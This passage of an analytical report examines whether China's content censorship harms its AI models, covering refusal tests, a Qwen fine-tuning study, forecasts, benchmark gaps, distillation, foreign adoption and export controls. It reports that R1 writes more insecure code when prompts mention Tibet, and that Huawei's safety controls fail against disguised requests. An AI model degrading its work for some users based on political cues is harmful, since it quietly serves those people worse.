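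That count leaves out answers that follow the official line, so QwQ-32B may still be censored. Naseh and colleagues also found the model much more heavily censored on its official website than when they ran it themselves, which suggests that Alibaba does much of the censoring with filters. A test of a downloaded model can therefore miss most of the censorship a user in China would experience.

The figure of about 85% comes from a different set of 1,156 prompts that the testing company Promptfoo gave R1 in early 2025. When Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts used a Chinese political setting to ask for harmful help that most AI companies forbid. Most of that 85% therefore probably reflects ordinary safety rules, and without an American model for comparison, the figure is weak evidence about the effect of the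 Party's rules.

Censorship may also be increasing. US officials found more signs of it in each new version of the Chinese models they tested, according to a government memo reported by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The US government has an interest in that conclusion, but the finding is consistent with a standard that requires tuning and regular retesting.

### Does general ability suffer?

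Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on human rights in China, argues that political distortion in a model also affects its answers on other subjects. This is plausible because a model uses the same parameters for many subjects, so training it to avoid one can change how it handles others.

Naseh and colleagues tested something close to this on a small Alibaba model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 worked reasoning examples and up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. When trained on all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The table compares its scores with those of a model trained on the reasoning examples alone.

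| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 84.6% | 81.2% |

Naseh and colleagues conclude that performance is largely unaffected. The MATH-500 score fell in every run with censored examples, but the drop didn't grow with the number of examples. With a single example, the score fell to 81.0%, so the difference may well be noise.

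They did find some leakage, however. The model began to censor other political subjects, and it more often answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but 30 examples about Taiwan had changed how the model handled chemistry, which is roughly the kind of effect that worries Wang.

Evidence from full-sized models suggests that content controls reduce performance only slightly. Huawei helped develop DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 with stronger controls on political and other harmful content, and reported that it performed less than 1% worse than the original, according to The Standard. Huawei said the controls were nearly 100% successful against common harmful requests, but only 40% successful when users disguised what they wanted. The performance figure comes from a company with a product to promote. It also measures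 only the effect of adding controls to a model that DeepSeek had already censored.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer political questions. Naseh and colleagues report that the resulting model, R1-1776, kept R1's performance on standard benchmarks, but they give no scores. If the political tuning had been holding back R1's reasoning, removing it might have improved performance.

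The best support for Wang comes from a November 2025 report by the American security company CrowdStrike. It reported that R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained nothing political, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Tibet doesn't make the programming any harder. CrowdStrike suggested that training on the Party line might have led the model to associate such words with something bad, though it couldn't confirm the cause. Ordinary coding benchmarks would miss this effect because their questions don't mention Tibet, so a model can keep its scores and still serve some customers worse.

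All of these tests change a model's tuning or its prompts, so they can't measure what it lost when its developers filtered the training data. That would require training two models that differ only in the political filter, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a large Chinese model.

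## Did DeepSeek prove the sceptics wrong?

Since no experiment has isolated how much filtering holds Chinese models back, most of the debate has been about how well those models perform. In 2023 several writers predicted that censorship would keep them well behind American ones. Then in January 2025 a little-known company, DeepSeek, released a model that came close to the best American ones, and many people decided that the sceptics had been wrong. But the sceptics had predicted different things, and some of their predictions were much less accurate than others.

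### The forecasts of 2023

Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, doubted that, given censorship, Chinese models in general would "approach the level of ChatGPT", as Wenhao Ma recalled in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026).

Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, made the sceptics' case in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, published in the South China Morning Post in May 2023. He called information the raw fuel of large language models and wrote that censorship "encumbers China with small language models". As evidence, he cited a survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. The survey gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content in 2022, against an average of 20 across 70 countries.

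Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, to persuade American lawmakers that they could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. They said China trailed by "years, not months", and Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. They blamed the gap partly on censorship, but also on Chinese labs' reliance on foreign research and American chips. Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones.

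On censorship, the essay argued that developers had only crude tools for limiting what a model says, so every restriction also made it less useful. It said Chinese companies would restrict their models more because they had more to lose from a bad answer. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that models there weren't allowed to count to ten, because that includes eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The essay acknowledged that Chinese AI might "turn a corner".

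Others expected the rules to do little harm. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued in the Taipei Times in October 2023 that regulation would help Chinese AI companies, at least in the short term. Regulators had softened the draft rules, and the big technology companies could easily afford to comply. Zhang also expected Chinese courts and agencies to treat them leniently, while American companies faced lawsuits over copyright and privacy. Zhang thought this leniency might entrench the big companies and stifle innovation in the long run.

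Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, went further in a South China Morning Post article, *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu pointed out that the rules covered only public chatbots, and expected most of the economic gains to come from industrial systems, such as a Huawei model that monitors coal mines. Lu thought a chip shortage and the loss of top researchers to the United States would hold China back more than censorship.

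### How close have Chinese models come?

DeepSeek was founded in the summer of 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 and said it had spent a fraction of what American companies were spending. A week later its app topped the iPhone charts in six countries, including the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in a single day, a stock-market record.

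In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far R1 lagged behind closed models. For each open-weight model, he calculated the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score and the day its weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

| Model | Developer | Year | Days behind at release |
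|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 2026 | 175 |

A model that scores well on benchmarks isn't always useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping. They were more impressed by two Chinese models from summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they judged capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

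Kimi K3.1 Pro came even closer. When Moonshot began selling access on 23 October 2026, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other ranking, the Intelligence Index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Three other leading American models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all scored 53. Kimi's lag on the Progress Index was only 52 days if counted from 23 October instead of 4 November, when the weights were released.

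The lead over those three models didn't last. By 4 December Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models probably account for most of the change, though Artificial Analysis also changes the tests between versions of the index. On the Progress Index, Kimi scored 337 on 3 December and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

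Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, beat both Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It is a large model, with 2.4 trillion parameters. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens (small pieces of text), according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2, half the price of Opus 5.5.

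On public tests, the best Chinese models are about two to four months behind the best American ones. The real gap may be wider, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that some leading Chinese AI founders put China roughly two years behind and blame a shortage of computing power. Their estimate is hard to reconcile with the test scores, unless they mean computing capacity itself or are allowing for unreleased American models.

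### Which forecasts held up?

Xu's forecast failed outright. R1 matched a level that American companies first reached in September 2024, well beyond the ChatGPT of 2023. Xu now makes a different argument. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, call DeepSeek's chatbot "highly competitive" and base their pessimism on computing power, talent and weak demand in the Chinese economy. They now treat censorship as just one of several things that lower the quality of Chinese data. Their new forecast is about a whole industrial revolution, so a good chatbot isn't enough to refute it.

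Roach was wrong because Freedom House's score measures what an ordinary person in China can read online, and a lab can collect far more. Chinese developers train on plenty of foreign text, as the last section described. James Wang, an American venture investor, told ChinaFile that the data everyone uses is "largely the same".

The *Foreign Affairs* essay holds up better than its title might suggest. It described the gap in mid-2023, when Baidu's Ernie Bot was mediocre, and didn't say the gap would last. But it was out of date within about a year and a half, and its warning about regulation rested partly on the April draft, whose hardest requirements soon disappeared.

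The optimists were closer to being right, though partly for the wrong reasons. Zhang expected rich, established companies to cope with the rules, but the breakthrough came from a start-up that didn't exist when the draft rules came out. Although the rules didn't stop Chinese AI companies from succeeding, there is little sign that they helped much. Lu was right to worry more about chips, but the models that changed foreign opinion were general-purpose ones. Chatbots that offer such models to the Chinese public fall under the rules that Lu thought the important uses of AI would escape.

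### Compared with what?

R1 disproves the claim that China's content rules make near-frontier models impossible, but the rules may still hold the industry back. R1 came out 130 days after its American equivalent. Without the rules, DeepSeek might have taken just as long, finished a month sooner, or got there first. We can't tell which, because there is no second Chinese industry with the same chips and engineers but no content rules to compare it with. DeepSeek also succeeded, so its record doesn't show whether other start-ups gave up because they couldn't afford the required tests.

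The gap does put a rough limit on how much the content rules could be holding back the leading Chinese labs. If China's industry would at best have drawn level with America's without the rules, they can't have set these labs back by more than their whole lag, which is now about three months on public tests. Someone who thinks China would otherwise be ahead would have to explain how it would get there with so many fewer chips. The limit also applies only to what the tests measure, and they contain few questions about Chinese politics.

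Chips probably account for a good part of those three months. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Engineers at Chinese labs also spend time adapting models to domestic chips, as Alvin Wang Graylin explained in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

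The loss of talent is harder to separate from politics. Many of the best Chinese researchers work in the United States, and if some of them left because of political control in general, that control would have contributed to a shortage of talent. The content rules for chatbots would account for a small part of this effect at most. The trend may also be turning, as James Wang has noticed more Chinese entrepreneurs wanting to build their companies at home since DeepSeek's success.

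Learning from foreign models may make the rules look less damaging than they are. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If filtering has left gaps in a Chinese model's knowledge, answers from an American model trained without the Party's rules could fill some of them. SinoInsider (2026) cites an investigation in which Anthropic counted more than 16 million queries made for this purpose by Chinese labs, from over 24,000 accounts. In April 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had also trained its next model, then unreleased, this way.

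None of this shows how much of any model's ability comes from distillation. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes China's low training costs to more efficient designs as well as distillation. But if Chinese labs overtook the American ones, they would have less to copy, and any hidden harm from filtering might start to show.

Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, may be the most useful comparison. Amazon doesn't have to follow the Party line and can buy the best chips, yet Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. This isn't a fair test of the two countries, because American companies mostly keep their best models closed. But it suggests that freedom from Chinese content rules matters less than several other things, such as good engineers and a decision to put serious effort into open models.

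### Does the protected home market make up for the rules?

The Party's control of information also keeps out competitors. ChatGPT and Google aren't available in China, so Chinese companies have a huge market largely to themselves. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) suggested that some of that demand may come from people who want a decent search engine.

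China's protected market gives companies users and feedback, which help them improve their models, but it has brought in less money than one might expect. Guo and Xu put the leading Chinese chatbots at between 10 and 150 million monthly users each, mostly in China and often paying little or nothing, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users worldwide. Though protected from OpenAI, Chinese companies still face fierce competition from one another.

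Chinese models compete directly with American ones abroad, so protection in their home market can't explain their success overseas. Foreign customers' choices are therefore a better test of whether censorship drives people away.

### Do foreign customers care about censorship?

Many developers don't seem to be put off by the censorship in Chinese models. ChinaFile found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI were regularly among the ten most-used labs in the second half of 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter's weekly ranking, according to Lingua Sinica. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology website VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use chatbots for questions like "Where is my order?", and that Taiwan rarely comes up.

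Estimates of how many American businesses use Chinese models vary widely. Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z said that 80% of the start-ups that approach the firm use a Chinese open model. Ramp, a financial company with more than 50,000 business customers, estimated that 0.1% of American businesses subscribe to DeepSeek. Both could be roughly right, because Casado was talking about young technology companies, which can download a model for free, while Ramp was counting businesses that pay DeepSeek. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers, or rents it from Amazon, wouldn't appear in Ramp's figure.

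Open weights explain much of this success. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to The Decoder. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen models by March 2026. Developers who download a model also avoid the company's filters and can retrain it, as Perplexity did with R1.

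The best-known argument on the other side, published in East Asia Forum in 2026, is that Beijing's commitment to political control imposes an unavoidable "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions. According to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), the article pointed out that most large enterprises still buy from American providers or through American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are much less common. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026.

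Those download figures are weaker evidence than they look. They compare a whole year with half a year, and at the same pace 2026 would end with 70 million downloads, a fall of 59% rather than 80%. The 2025 total also includes the rush after R1's release. Many people who wanted the app already had it by 2026, and app downloads exclude developers who use the model in other ways. Most importantly, the figures don't show why people lost interest. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told ChinaFile that some businesses tried DeepSeek and then switched to cheap, capable models from American companies, which sounds like ordinary competition.

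The article also relied on the figure of 85% for R1's refusals, most of which probably reflects ordinary safety rules.

Censorship should matter most to customers who need honest answers about China, such as newspapers, schools and governments. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies in several languages and found that they exposed users to official Chinese narratives, including on religion, culture and international relations. Running the model on a Swedish server would leave much of the slant in place, because it comes from training. But these customers are probably a small part of the market, and no survey seems to show how many of them have turned down a Chinese model because of censorship.

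### Bans and export controls are different problems

Most government bans on DeepSeek are about data. Under its privacy policy, the company collects and stores users' personal data in China. Several US federal agencies and states, Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan have restricted its use on government devices or by officials, and Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. DeepSeek would still face these bans if it answered questions about Tiananmen freely but kept its servers in China.

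Concerns about political slant and data security sometimes appear together. A US House committee accused DeepSeek of spreading propaganda and of sending user data through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. The two concerns need different remedies, though. A business worried about its data can run the model outside DeepSeek's own service, but this doesn't address political slant. Amazon, for example, told ChinaFile that it doesn't share customers' inputs or the models' outputs with the companies that made the models.

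On 16 October 2026 Beijing itself gave foreign users a new worry when two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, and asked for comments by 15 November. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would be exempt, and that open-source releases would get licences automatically. Within a week, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

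These controls restrict who may have the technology, not what a chatbot may say, so any loss of foreign customers they cause shouldn't be counted as harm from censorship. But they could increase that harm. Foreign developers can ignore Chinese filters and servers mainly because the models' weights are open. Without open weights, more customers would have to use the censored service or go elsewhere.

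Opinions differ on how likely Beijing is to cut off the supply of open Chinese models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was only making clear that it could. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, though companies often do that for commercial reasons.
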